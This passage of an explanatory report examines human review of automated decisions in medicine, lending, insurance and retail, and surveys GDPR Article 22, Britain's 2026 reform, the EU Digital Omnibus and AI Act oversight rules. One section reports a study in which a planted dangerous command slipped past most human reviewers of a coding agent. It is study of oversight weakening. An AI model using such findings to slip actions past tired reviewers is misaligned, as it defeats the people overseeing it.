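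The second group's answers were slightly less accurate, off by 18.0 points on average against 17.4. More worryingly, participants adjusted only 60% of the estimates that were off by at least 26 points, compared with 64% of those with smaller errors, and they made smaller adjustments to the worst estimates. They were also more confident in their answers than the group that could not change the estimates.

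These participants had a harder job than many real reviewers because they received no feedback and had no information that the model lacked. On paper, a pupil who does far worse than her background suggests looks just like one who does as expected, so the participants had no way to spot the largest errors. An underwriter who can phone an employer could discover errors of this kind.

*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 227 professional radiologists read chest X-rays. They sometimes had the patient's clinical history, sometimes an AI program's estimate of how likely each condition was, and sometimes both or neither. The program was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, judged against the pooled opinion of five specialists. Radiologists who saw its estimates moved their own assessments closer to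 them but became no more accurate on average.

Gains and losses cancel out in the average. The program's confident estimates that a condition was absent improved the radiologists' readings, while its uncertain estimates made them worse. Agarwal and colleagues found that radiologists gave the program too little weight compared with their own opinion. They also treated the two as independent evidence, although both came largely from the same image. If a radiologist suspects pneumonia because of a faint shadow, and the program's estimate is based on the same shadow, its agreement should not make her much surer.

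These radiologists gave good advice too little weight, while those in Dratsch's experiment trusted bad advice too much. The results are compatible because the tasks differed and people can misjudge advice in either direction. Radiologists in both experiments were poor at judging when to follow the advice.

Explaining an AI's recommendation can make reviewers more likely to follow it. According to the Harvard Business School AI Institute, *The Narrative AI Advantage?*, by Jacqueline Lane and colleagues, tested the effect of explanations by having 72 experts and 156 other volunteers screen 48 entries to a global health competition. Some worked alone, some saw an AI recommendation, and some saw the recommendation with written reasons. Over about 3,000 decisions, screeners with AI were 19% more likely to side with its recommendation, especially when it was to reject an entry. The written reasons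 increased their reliance on the AI, and the more persuasive the text, the more they agreed. Both groups with AI still made better decisions than the group without it.

### What an override rate can't tell

The override rate is the fraction of reviewed cases in which a person changes the system's result. It is the obvious way to check on reviewers because an organisation already has the data. Suppose three lenders each have an officer review 1,000 refusals.

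| | Wrong refusals | Wrong ones corrected | Sound ones overturned | Override rate | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate software, careful officer | 20 | 18 | 2 | 2% | 4 |
| Poor software, idle officer | 200 | 20 | 0 | 2% | 180 |
| Accurate software, careless officer | 20 | 1 | 19 | 2% | 38 |

All three lenders would report an override rate of 2%. But the first officer removes four-fifths of the errors, the second removes one-tenth, and the third nearly doubles them. To judge its officer, a lender needs to know which refusals were wrong, for example by having someone independently rework a random sample of cases. The students who changed 63% of their estimates showed that a high override rate is no more informative.

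The rate also covers only reviewed cases. The ICO found recruiters who looked only at high-scoring candidates, much like the manager in its guidance who rejected red-rated candidates at a glance. Such a recruiter might overturn many of the software's favourable scores and appear independent, even though every candidate the software marked down stays rejected.

Data from a hospital system in the United States show how hard such figures are to interpret. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) covers 389 radiologists who read 117,063 scans for blood clots in the lungs. When the software detected a clot, it moved the scan to the top of the queue and showed an orange alert, but a radiologist made the diagnosis. Radiologists rejected 30% of the clots the software reported in its first year and 12% in its second.

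The radiologists may have learned that the software was usually right, or they may have stopped checking it properly. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues say their data fit both explanations. Patients' death rates stayed roughly the same, which is some evidence against serious harm, though deaths depend on much besides this diagnosis. The number of these scans each radiologist read per month also nearly doubled, from 5.3 to 10.4.

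Differences between radiologists are just as hard to interpret. Those who moved their cursor over only 8% of the alerts, and so seldom opened the details, agreed with 81% of the reported clots, as did those who moved it over 45%. The first group may have been ignoring the software and the second examining it closely, but a manager who looked only at override rates could not tell them apart. Some radiologists rejected half of the reported clots and others hardly any. Unless their patients were very different, at least some must have rejected too many or too few.

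### Approving a coding agent's commands

Software developers increasingly review the work of coding agents, AI programs that write code and run commands. Early in 2026, Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, required users to approve each action by default, but they could turn these requests off. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that experienced users did so more often. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was above 40%.

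Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people who had used it around ten times. A turn is the work the agent does between a user's instruction and its next stop. Anthropic interprets this as a change from approving every step to watching the agent and stepping in.

That is plausible, but the interruptions are weak evidence that people were catching mistakes. In about a third of them, the user supplied missing technical context or a correction. In another 17%, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and some users stopped it because they had all the help they needed. Interruptions may also have risen partly because fewer users were approving each step. Someone who does so can correct the agent at the next request and has less need to interrupt. And people who stay for 750 sessions may have differed from the others from the start.

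Users approve 97% of the requests they receive, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most commands are harmless, so this could be sound judgement. The same users reject 39% of the agent's proposed plans, which shows that they object when they have something substantial to consider.

To find out what the 97% meant, the company hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and replaced one request in each session with a plainly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. Testers stopped about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session, but about 5% after 50 or more requests. This is probably the clearest measurement of how repetition makes reviewers less vigilant, because the error was known, rare and serious.

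An automatic check stopped 937 of the same commands and let 116 through. The testers had refused six of those 116, so adding their review to the automatic check would have raised the share of dangerous commands stopped from 89.0% to 89.6%.

The testers' own files were not at risk in the study environment, so developers working on their own computers may be more careful. Anthropic also published the results to support a change it wanted to make. From 14 August 2026, new sessions on several of its plans use the automatic check by default, and people review far fewer individual commands. The company still recommends that users check the agent's actions themselves before major changes to systems that customers depend on.

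### Where people did add accuracy

In all these experiments, a reviewer's value depends on what she is compared with. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments that tested people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination did worse than whichever of the two was better alone. That is a demanding standard. If a doctor alone is right 80% of the time, software alone 90% and the two together 87%, the software has helped the doctor, but the hospital would have done better using the software alone.

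According to MIT Sloan's summary of the work, combinations of people and AI did better on tasks where people alone outperformed the AI, and on tasks that involved creating something. This fits the experiments with radiologists. Someone who is better than the software overall is more likely to know when to overrule it, while someone who is worse will often replace its right answers with wrong ones.

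In several examples from medicine, people did improve the results. In *Bidirectional human-AI collaboration in brain tumour assessments* (2025), radiologists became more accurate with AI support, and the AI model became more accurate with support from radiologists. Their confidence also matched their accuracy more closely, which would help a hospital decide which scans need another reader. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes an analysis of more than 2,100 written cases in which mixed groups of doctors and AI models did best. Their advantage was greatest on open-ended questions with many possible diagnoses. Both studies combined people's judgements with those of machines, which demands more of a person than confirming an answer already on the screen.

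The fact-checking experiment shows how quickly a person's contribution can shrink. Participants judged whether statements were true with help from GPT-4o, a leading model in 2024. The most accurate arrangement let the model decide the cases where it was confident and left the rest to people, and it was clearly more accurate than the model alone. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky then estimated that with GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026, the best arrangement would still send some statements to people but would be only negligibly more accurate than full automation. The estimate is based on the participants' earlier behaviour, and they were not professional fact-checkers.

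Reviewers may keep an advantage for longer where they have information the software lacks. In the chest X-ray experiment, when radiologists could read the patient's history, including the treating doctor's notes and laboratory results, their estimates moved about 4% closer to the specialists' opinion. The AI program had only the image, partly because privacy law makes such records hard to obtain for training. A hospital would lose this benefit if it cut reading time so much that radiologists stopped opening the history, even if they still signed every report.

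## Why organisations cut review: cost, volume, speed and blame

A hospital that cuts its radiologists' reading time sees the saving in that month's staff costs, while any loss of accuracy may take years to appear. Much the same is true of lenders, insurers and shops, although money is not always their main reason for cutting review.

### What a review costs

Around 2011, American health insurers spent 99 cents processing a claim that software settled and $3.99 processing a delayed claim, which often needed manual work. These figures come from a survey of more than 453 million claims by the insurers' trade association, reported in the trade magazine Managed Healthcare Executive. Software settled 37% of claims in 2002 and 79% in 2011. The $3 gap probably overstates what a person adds to the cost, because delayed claims tend to be the difficult ones. Part of the rise in automation came from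 the switch to electronic filing. Doctors filed 44% of claims electronically in 2002 and 94% in 2011, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Electronic claims offer faster receipt, processing*.

Medical judgement costs far more. Former executives told ProPublica that an insurer could spend a few hundred dollars to process a denial when a nurse screened the claim and a doctor reviewed it. Small claims were cheaper to pay, so Cigna paid many of them unread. PxDx, the program behind the 1.2-second denials, made denials cheap too. In 2014 Cigna considered adding a test of the nervous system to the program's list, and expected to deny more than 17,800 claims a year and save about $2.4 million, or $135 a claim. If a proper review had cost $300, reviewing only the denied claims would have cost $5.3 million, more than twice the expected savings.

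When Cigna added the test to the list, it switched from approving patients' claims for the test to refusing them, in both cases without anyone reading them. Cigna later said that it passed any savings on to clients, but ProPublica reported that the company gave no evidence of how much.

Estimates of what it costs for a person to read a mammogram differ about tenfold. Hill and Roadevin (2026), in *Economic evaluation of artificial intelligence for cancer detection*, put one human reading in Britain at £25.11 and the software at £5.91 per examination, including licence, computing and oversight. Lyth, Gialias and colleagues (2025), in *Results from a Swedish model-based analysis of the cost-effectiveness*, used €2.70 for a human reading and €1.90 for the software licence. The Swedish figure assumes a radiologist costs €79 an hour and reads 29 examinations in that time. At that pace, the British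 figure would come to £728 an hour, so it must cover much more than the time spent reading images.

Linköping University Hospital in Sweden introduced AI software for breast screening in 2021 and has two radiologists read only the riskiest 30% of examinations. In a Swedish cost model, using the software for 1,000 women screened from age 40 to 74 saves €20,703 through 11,810 fewer readings, but the licence costs €20,840. The programme is still about €59,000 cheaper overall, on the assumption that AI helps find more cancers early, when treatment costs less.

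In the British model, replacing one of the two readers with software saves £31 per woman over her lifetime, and replacing both saves £160. Hill and Roadevin conclude that replacing both is the most cost-effective choice. Their model predicts 1,506 breast cancer deaths per 100,000 women with one reader plus software, and 1,535 with software alone. On these figures, keeping one reader would prevent 29 deaths per 100,000 women at a cost of about £12.8 million, or some £440,000 per death prevented.

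That result is less certain than it looks. In the model, the last reader adds only about 10 years of life in good health across all 100,000 women, which is hard to reconcile with 29 deaths. The range of the model's estimate for software alone also includes a loss of health compared with double reading. At the Swedish price, two human readings would cost less than the £5.91 used in the model for the software.

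### More cases than readers

Some organisations would struggle to review every case even if they were willing to pay. Hill and Roadevin cite Royal College of Radiologists figures showing that Britain has 29% fewer consultant radiologists than it needs, a shortfall the college expects to reach 39% by 2029. About one in four breast radiologists will probably retire within five years. Some screening services already send images to outside firms or other hospitals because their own staff cannot keep up.

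The screening programme performed 1.95 million mammograms in 2023–24. Reading each one twice takes 3.9 million readings, not counting any needed to settle disagreements. At Linköping's reading pace, dropping the second reading would free about 67,000 hours a year, the working time of roughly 40 full-time radiologists. That would help with the 29% shortfall, but the shortfall covers scans of every kind, not just mammograms.

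Upstart handled more loans because it chose to grow. Upstart (2026) reported that its lending rose 86% in 2025 while its staff grew 18%, so each employee supported about 58% more lending. Since the automated share of its loans stayed near 90%, the number needing a human check probably grew faster than the staff. If so, either each check took less time or Upstart moved people from other work to do the checks.

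Automation can also add to the volume of work that justifies it. American insurers often require a doctor to get approval, called prior authorisation, before they will pay for a treatment. Healthcare Economist (2026) notes that the cost of each authorisation is falling while the number of interactions each one requires is rising. A doctor's office that can produce a request or an appeal in seconds has less reason not to send one, and the insurer then needs more automation to respond.

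### Customers who won't wait

In a survey reported by the payments magazine Digital Transactions, 45% of executives at large online retailers with automated flags named excessive manual review as a challenge, making it the most commonly named one. HealthEdge, which sells software that reduces manual processing of insurance claims, puts the delay for claims that need such processing at one to two weeks in its paper *How Improving Auto-Adjudication Rates Can Enhance Health Plan Performance*. Those claims must spend most of that time in a queue, which an insurer could also shorten by hiring more staff.

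The cost of delay depends on how many genuine customers cancel. At the shop that sells $100 items, reviewing 100 held orders added $860 to profit, and each genuine order earned $30. The gain from review would disappear if about 29 of the 82 genuine customers cancelled. Fewer cancellations would erase it if those customers never came back, and a takeaway restaurant might lose enough orders to erase it within half an hour.

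If Ana has to wait until morning for a lender's decision, she may take another lender's offer that evening. Applicants with other offers are often the safest borrowers, so a slow lender may be left with applicants who have no other offers.

### What merchants plan to spend

In Visa's *2026 Global eCommerce Payments & Fraud Report*, 52% of merchants expect their spending on fraud staff to stay flat or fall over the next two years. If orders grow, even a flat budget will cover manual checks on a smaller share of them. By contrast, 56% expect to spend more on tools, though that is down from 63% a year earlier. The share of merchants whose top priority is to minimise costs has risen from 10% to 29% in two years.

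More than half of merchants say they spend a growing amount of time on fraud, and only 13% have managed to save any. 62% say saving time will be a moderate or major factor in what they buy next.

Council members review far fewer orders by hand than other large merchants do, yet only 13% of them put cost first, compared with 30% of the others. About half put the customer's experience first. The wish to avoid delaying or insulting good customers may explain their low rate of review better than reviewers' wages do.

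### Savings now, errors later

Suppose a manager of loan officers ends human review of refusals and saves $10,000 a month. The saving appears in her budget within weeks. The harm falls on refused applicants, and if one of them sues, the legal department pays two years later, when the manager may have another job. Even a careful, well-meaning manager can misjudge this decision, because she sees only the saving.

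Cigna's planning had the same imbalance. The 2014 presentation gave the savings from refusing nerve tests in dollars, but described the effect on patients as "a negative customer experience" and possible extra bills. The company also sent its medical directors a monthly scorecard showing how quickly they had cleared PxDx cases.

Mistaken denials were reversed slowly, if at all. Nick van Terheyden, a doctor in Maryland, contested Cigna's refusal to pay for a $350 blood test. A second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal, but an outside reviewer overturned it seven months after the test. Few patients persist that long, and Cigna expected only 5% to appeal denials made through its PxDx system.

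Low appeal rates are common in American health insurance. Economy for Everyone's *AI and Claims & Eligibility Systems* (2026), citing the health-policy organisation KFF, reports that patients in Medicare Advantage, the private plans that many older Americans use, appealed 11.5% of refused authorisations and won 80.7% of those appeals. For every 1,000 refusals, insurers reversed about 93 on appeal, and patients did not appeal 885. People with strong cases are more likely to appeal, so the error rate among the 885 is probably lower than 80.7%, but a manager who counts only reversals as errors would find none among them.

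Companies also present automation to investors as an achievement. Upstart's chief executive, Dave Girouard, called its growth in lending and revenue relative to staff "a ratio any business would die for". The company publishes its automation rate every quarter, so if it added human checks after finding a fault, investors would see the rate fall. That doesn't mean Upstart avoids checks to protect the figure. A firm that also published its error rate would give its managers a reason to care about both.

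Review is also easy to cut when nobody is responsible for keeping it. Suppose the risk committee at Ana's lender approves new software on condition that officers check every decision. Six months later the project team has moved to other work, and the officers report to an operations manager who has a target for cost per application. The committee never decided when checking should end or who could end it, so the manager reduces it a little each quarter without breaking any rule.

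### The usual sequence

Organisations that withdraw reviewers gradually tend to follow a similar order. The numbers below are for a lender with 1,000 applications a day.

| Stage | Files people read | Errors they can find |
|---|---|---|
| Side-by-side trial, in which people decide and the software's answers have no effect | 1,000 | Any |
| Full checking, with the software's answer on the screen | 1,000 | Any, though automation bias hides some |
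| Checking of doubtful cases | 300 | Those where the software was unsure |
| Checking of complaints | 15 | Those that an applicant notices and contests |

The results of each stage are used to justify the next. If officers rarely change the system's high-confidence decisions when they check every case, the lender can reasonably stop sending them those decisions. But that finding becomes less reliable as applicants and software change, and by the last stage a low number of complaints may be the only evidence that the system still works.

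The order is not universal. Michigan went from examiners to automatic findings in one step, and Cigna's small claims had no reviewer to lose.

Withdrawing human review gradually can also hide a loss if each step is compared with the starting point. Lyth and colleagues modelled several steps beyond Linköping's current practice. The furthest leaves 70% of examinations to software and has one radiologist read the rest. They assume that the hospital's present arrangement, which uses AI, finds cancer in 0.61% of examinations, against 0.51% for ordinary double reading, and that the furthest step would lower the hospital's rate by 9%, to about 0.56%. That step would still find more cancers than double reading, but fewer than the hospital finds now. A hospital that compared each step only with double reading could keep removing readers until it had lost the whole improvement.

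### Who takes the blame

Fear of blame can keep a person in the process after she has lost most of her influence over it. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) examined well-known accidents involving automated systems and their press coverage, and found that responsibility can fall on someone who had little control over what the system did. The term comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. According to EPIC, an organisation for ethnographers, a moral crumple zone instead protects the technology, at the expense of its nearest operator.

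If Ana's officer signs hundreds of refusals an hour and one proves unlawful, the lender can blame the officer because she signed it. This gives the lender a reason to keep her in the job, but not a strong one to give her time to read what she signs.

Blame also affects what reviewers do with the software's advice. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (2021), Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer asked 2,000 American adults to judge doctors whose decisions had harmed a patient. In *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (2026), Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues repeated the experiment with 1,202 Americans and added 1,358 members of the German public and 248 German doctors. German courts rely heavily on medical experts, while American juries consist of lay people.

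Each participant read about a patient with ovarian cancer who came to harm after chemotherapy. Her doctor had either followed or rejected an AI system's advice on whether to use the standard dose. Participants then rated how reasonable the doctor's decision was, from 1 to 7. Grouping the average ratings by the dose the patient received separates the effect of the advice from the effect of the treatment.

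| Who judged | Dose given | AI had advised it | AI had advised the other dose |
|---|---|---|---|
| American public | Standard | 5.45 | 5.03 |
| American public | Nonstandard | 5.16 | 4.74 |
| German doctors | Standard | 6.03 | 5.79 |
| German doctors | Nonstandard | about 6.1 | 5.31 |
| German public | Standard | 5.24 | 4.94 |
| German public | Nonstandard | 4.80 | 4.73 |

In every row, respondents judged the same treatment less reasonable when the doctor had gone against the software. The difference was statistically significant in four of the six rows, but not for German doctors on the standard dose or the German public on the nonstandard one. Tacconelli and colleagues stress that when the AI advised a nonstandard dose, accepting and rejecting the advice seemed about equally reasonable to respondents, so a doctor who keeps to standard care has some protection. These results come from one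 invented case in which the patient always came to harm, whereas real court trials include competing experts and much more evidence.

The effect was larger for radiologists. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment in which more than 1,300 people judged a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed or a cancer. AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* reports what shares of participants sided with the patient in the brain-bleed case.

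| What participants read | Sided with the patient |
|---|---|
| No AI was involved | 56.3% |
| AI also missed the bleed | 50.0% |
| AI also missed it, and 1% of its all-clears are wrong | 34.0% |
| AI found the bleed | 72.9% |
| AI found it, but half of its alarms are false | 48.8% |

A radiologist who dismisses a correct alarm is therefore in more legal danger than one who never had the software. The easiest way to avoid that danger is to act on every alarm, which sends healthy patients for needless tests. Grayson Baird, who worked on the experiment, makes this point in Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*, and adds that this raises healthcare costs for everyone. The legal pressure mainly encourages radiologists to accept alarms, and gives them little reason to accept an all-clear they doubt. The last row suggests a partial remedy,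 since jurors who knew how often the software raised false alarms were much more forgiving.

Fear of blame can even add review, since a hospital worried about lawsuits might pay for readings that it would cut if it considered only its wage bill. In a later experiment by the same group, 282 people judged a radiologist who had missed a bleed that AI had flagged. Nearly 75% found fault when the radiologist had read the scan only once, after the flag, compared with 53% when the radiologist had read it both before and after. Michael Bernstein, one of the researchers, told AJMC (2026) that the extra reading takes longer but should lower the legal risk. Reading the scan first also lets the radiologist form an opinion before seeing the software's.

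### Where the saved time goes

A hospital short of radiologists has good reason to stop reading some images twice if that shortens the wait for biopsies. Delay also hurts patients who need an insurer's approval for treatment and borrowers who need a loan because their car has broken down. If software can settle the easy cases about as well as people can, requiring a person to review all of them protects few people and makes many others wait.

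Prior authorisation shows some sign of this division of labour. Healthcare Economist finds that AI mostly helps with the simplest requests, while people still decide the most complex. But this does not show that the complex requests get any more attention than before, and the same article warns that the cost of the AI may offset some or all of the savings.

Linköping's figures show how that can happen. The licence costs about as much as the readings it replaces. If the hospital pays for it by cutting radiologists' hours, it cannot give those hours to biopsies. Keeping the hours may benefit patients, but it raises the hospital's total spending.

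Ana's lender could check its own records to see whether reviewing fewer files gave officers more time for each one or only saved money. When officers spent three minutes on each of 1,000 applications a day, the work took 50 officer-hours. If they now review only the 300 doubtful files and still work 50 hours in total, each file gets 10 minutes. If their total has fallen to 15 hours, each file still gets three minutes, and the lender has kept the whole saving as money.

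Reading cases for longer is useful only if it improves decisions, so the lender would also need someone to rework a random sample of hard cases from before and after the change and compare the error rates. A hospital could do the same with difficult scans, and check whether patients now wait less for a biopsy. The evidence from merchants is little encouragement so far. The share of orders they review by hand has fallen since late 2023, but those who say they spend more time on fraud outnumber those who say they spend less by four to one.

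## General rights to a human decision

An organisation saves money by withdrawing human reviewers, but much of the harm falls on people outside it. A legal right to a human decision is one way to correct this. The European Union has had such a right since 2018, the United Kingdom rewrote its version in February 2026, and new duties in California and Colorado start on 1 January 2027. These laws differ mainly in when a human must step in, which for many decisions is only after somebody complains.

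### A ban, a remedy and a duty to build

A ban with exceptions forbids an organisation from leaving an important decision to software unless a listed exception applies. A right to review on request lets the software decide, but a person must review the decision if someone asks. A duty to build for oversight falls mainly on the system's maker, who must design the system so that people can follow what it does and overrule it.

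Suppose software at Ana's lender refuses 300 applications a day, and 5% of the refused applicants would ask for a review, the same percentage of patients that Cigna expected to appeal.

| Legal design | Refusals a person must read each day |
|---|---|
| Ban, and no exception applies | 300 |
| Ban, but an exception allows automation with review on request | 15 |
| Right to review on request | 15 |
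| Duty to build for oversight | No fixed number |

Only a ban without an applicable exception forces the lender to read every refusal. If an exception applies, the lender has the same work as under a right to review, so the breadth of the exceptions matters more than whether the law is called a ban. Even the 300 reviews could be cursory unless the law also says what a reviewer has to do.

### Article 22, clause by clause

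The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, covers automated decisions in the four paragraphs of Article 22.

Paragraph 1 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. An automatic refusal of credit qualifies, but a film recommendation normally does not. The wording left some doubt about whether a refused applicant had to invoke this right for it to bind the lender. In 2023 the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, confirmed that the paragraph prohibits such decisions even if nobody invokes the right.

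Paragraph 2 lifts the ban if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person has explicitly consented. A government can therefore exempt its own agencies by passing a law, provided the law contains safeguards.

Paragraph 3 requires an organisation relying on the contract or consent exception to let the person obtain human intervention, give her point of view and contest the decision. When a law authorises the automation, that law must set its own safeguards, which may differ from those in paragraph 3.

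Paragraph 4 forbids decisions based on sensitive data, such as health or religion, unless the person has explicitly consented or a law allows them for reasons of substantial public interest. It also requires safeguards in both cases.

European regulators have interpreted "necessary" strictly, so a lender's automation does not qualify if a less intrusive method would work as well. A lender with 40 applications a day would struggle to show that it needs software to decide alone, because an officer could read them all, but a lender with 40,000 has a much better case. The exception is therefore easiest to use at high volumes, when organisations already have the strongest reasons to cut review.

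### When a score is the decision

SCHUFA, the German credit bureau, calculates scores for how likely people are to repay and sells them to lenders. A woman who had been refused a loan asked it for details of her score. SCHUFA explained the method in general terms but kept the weights secret, and argued that lenders, not SCHUFA, made the decisions.

In December 2023 the Court of Justice ruled that calculating a score can itself be an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to make a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score almost always led to refusal. The Court reasoned that a narrower reading would leave a gap in protection, because the bureau would escape the rules by not making the final decision, and the lender could not explain a score it had not calculated.

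This makes it harder to satisfy the law with a nominal reviewer. If Ana's loan officer opens every file but refuses everyone whose bureau score is below 500, the lender can report a review share of 100%, even though the bureau has made a solely automated decision about each of those applicants. If the officer regularly approves people with low scores after reading their payslips, the score is only one piece of evidence. The Court did not specify what percentage of decisions must follow the score for a lender to be drawing strongly on it.

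Austria's Supreme Administrative Court applied the same reasoning later that month to a program for the public employment service. The program sorted jobseekers into three groups by their chances of finding work, and counsellors made the final decision. The court held that the counsellors' role did not settle the case, and sent it back for a finding on how far the program's result would determine what they did.

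### The right to an explanation

An applicant can contest a score effectively only if she knows what produced it. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (February 2025), a mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing about €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment. The Court of Justice ruled that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually used to reach her result. According to the law firm Hogan Lovells' *AI and Automated Decision-Making in the UK (Part I)* (2026), a complex description of an algorithm is clearly not enough under the ruling.

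The Court suggested that a company could explain how the outcome would have changed if the personal data had been different. A lender might tell Ana that it would have approved her if she had earned $300 more a month. If the software misread her income, she can see what to contest. A company that claims a trade secret must show the disputed information to the regulator or court, which decides how much the applicant may see.

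The Dutch data protection authority published draft guidance on explaining automated decisions in April 2026. According to Hogan Lovells, the guidance distinguishes a general account of a system from an explanation of one decision, and the authority expects companies to plan for both when they design the system. These explanations may lead more people to ask for a human reviewer and may give the reviewer something specific to check, but the guidance does not itself add a reviewer.

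### Uber's two reviewers

The best-known test of token human involvement was a lawsuit by ride-hailing drivers, most of them British, against Uber and its competitor Ola. They sued in Amsterdam, where both companies had European offices. Uber had closed the accounts of several drivers after its software detected signs of fraud. Uber said that a specialist team in Kraków investigated such cases, and that two employees had to agree before it closed an account.

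In 2021, a lower court accepted that Uber's employees had played a real role in its decisions about drivers. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal reversed that finding for some of the drivers in April 2023, because Uber had not shown that the employees' role was much more than symbolic. The drivers had not spoken with the employees who judged them, and Uber had said too little about those employees' knowledge and qualifications. In the related Ola case, the court treated the company's fraud scores for drivers as automated decisions and ordered Ola to explain them.

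On paper, Uber had two people review every case, as in double reading for breast screening. The appeal court required the company to produce evidence of what those reviewers contributed, which is a demanding standard for a firm that records only clicks. However, the court was ruling on a few drivers and the evidence Uber had offered about them. A company with detailed case notes might win with the same number of employees and the same error rate.

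### Britain replaces the ban

The United Kingdom kept Article 22 when it left the EU, but replaced it on 5 February 2026. *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* (Erskine-Fox, 2026) describes the change as a move from "ban-with-exceptions" to "allow-with-safeguards". The new rules do not apply to earlier decisions.

Organisations no longer need a contract, a law or explicit consent to let software make an important decision alone. They can, for example, rely on their legitimate interests, a general ground for using personal data that requires them to weigh those interests against the person's. They must tell people about the decision, let them comment on it and contest it, and provide human intervention. The old restriction largely remains for decisions that use sensitive data.

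This change affects lenders less than it seems to. British lenders could often rely on the contract exception already, and they already had to offer human intervention when they did. The change matters more to small lenders that could not show automation was necessary, and to organisations that have no contract with the people they judge, such as companies that label people as fraud risks.

In its draft guidance, the regulator calls a review after the decision "human intervention", to distinguish it from involvement beforehand. A lender can comply without anyone reading an applicant's file until the applicant objects. Under the guidance, the reviewer should then have the competence, authority and discretion to change the outcome. The consultation closed on 29 May 2026. The regulator is also preparing a statutory code on AI and automated decisions.

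Hogan Lovells says companies that operate in both Britain and the EU can either apply the stricter EU standard everywhere, which is simpler, or keep separate procedures and use the extra freedom in Britain. If most apply the EU standard everywhere, the reform may remove few reviewers. If they keep separate procedures, comparing the share of decisions that people review in the same company's British and EU operations, before and after February 2026, would give unusually good evidence of what the ban had achieved.

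### The EU argues over one clause

The European Commission proposed changes to Article 22 in November 2025 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package that amends several digital laws. The Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026) sets out the proposal, which would have replaced the right not to be subject to automated decisions with a statement that organisations may make them only under the listed exceptions. The proposal would also have let an organisation use the contract exception even if a person could have made the decision.

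The second change would affect the number of reviewers more. It would remove the strict reading of "necessary", so the lender with 40 applications a day could automate as freely as the one with 40,000. An explanatory passage would still say that organisations should choose the least intrusive of several equally effective automated methods, but this comparison would not include decisions made by a person.

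The Council represents the governments of the EU's member states. Its first draft, dated 20 February 2026, appeared to remove the changes to Article 22, according to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). In *The Digital Omnibus*, EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, took this and other deletions as a sign that policymakers were listening to critics.

By May, a later draft from the Council of the EU (2026) had restored the phrase "right not to be subject", but it also brought back the clause allowing automated decisions under a contract whether or not a person could make them. It kept the right to human intervention afterwards. For loans, the result would be close to the British one, with a remedy after an automated decision instead of a ban on making it.

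That draft failed at the end of June, when a minority led by Germany and Poland blocked it. EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus is going on summer break. Your rights are not* (2026) says some governments opposed the text because it did not deregulate enough. Blocking it was therefore not necessarily a vote for more human review.

The governments agreed on a negotiating position on 21 October (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* (White) reports that the position keeps the existing definition of personal data and changes the rules on cookies and AI training. White's article does not mention Article 22, so it does not show whether the May wording survived. Rudl expects the position to be contentious (*Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, 2026). Talks between the institutions cannot start until the European Parliament has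 agreed on its own position, so the 2018 text of Article 22 remains in force.

### Systems that people can stop

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act concerns how high-risk AI systems are built. This legal category includes software for judging creditworthiness, selecting job applicants and deciding eligibility for public benefits. The creditworthiness category excludes software used to detect financial fraud.

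Article 14 requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, watch for faults, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. They should also remain aware of automation bias. A separate article requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

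None of this normally obliges anyone to read a particular case. In Baum and Laux's terms, Article 14 usually requires a switch, not a gate. Ana's lender could buy software with a clear explanation and an override button, train two supervisors to monitor it, and still let it refuse 300 people a day without anyone reading their applications. Good design should make the remaining reviews more useful, but it does not determine how many cases are reviewed.

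The exception concerns systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features. At least two competent people must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it. EU or national law can waive this requirement for police, border and asylum work where it would be disproportionate. Elsewhere, the requirement prevents organizations from reviewing only some matches or using a single reviewer, which are two of the usual ways review shrinks. It does not prevent both reviewers from spending less time on each match.

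Most high-risk duties were due to apply in August 2026, or August 2027 for AI in products such as medical devices. The EU has since postponed them in a separate part of the Digital Omnibus, which received final approval in June 2026, according to EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). The duties for AI in medical devices now apply from August 2028. CADE's *EU Council agrees position to simplify implementation of AI rules* gives 2 December 2027 as the date the governments wanted for stand-alone systems. These include credit scoring, so lenders will probably have to comply from December 2027, 16 months later than originally planned.

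### California rewards a real reviewer

California's privacy regulator completed its rules on automated decisions in September 2025. Businesses that use automated technology for important decisions about lending, housing, education, work or healthcare have until 1 January 2027 to comply.

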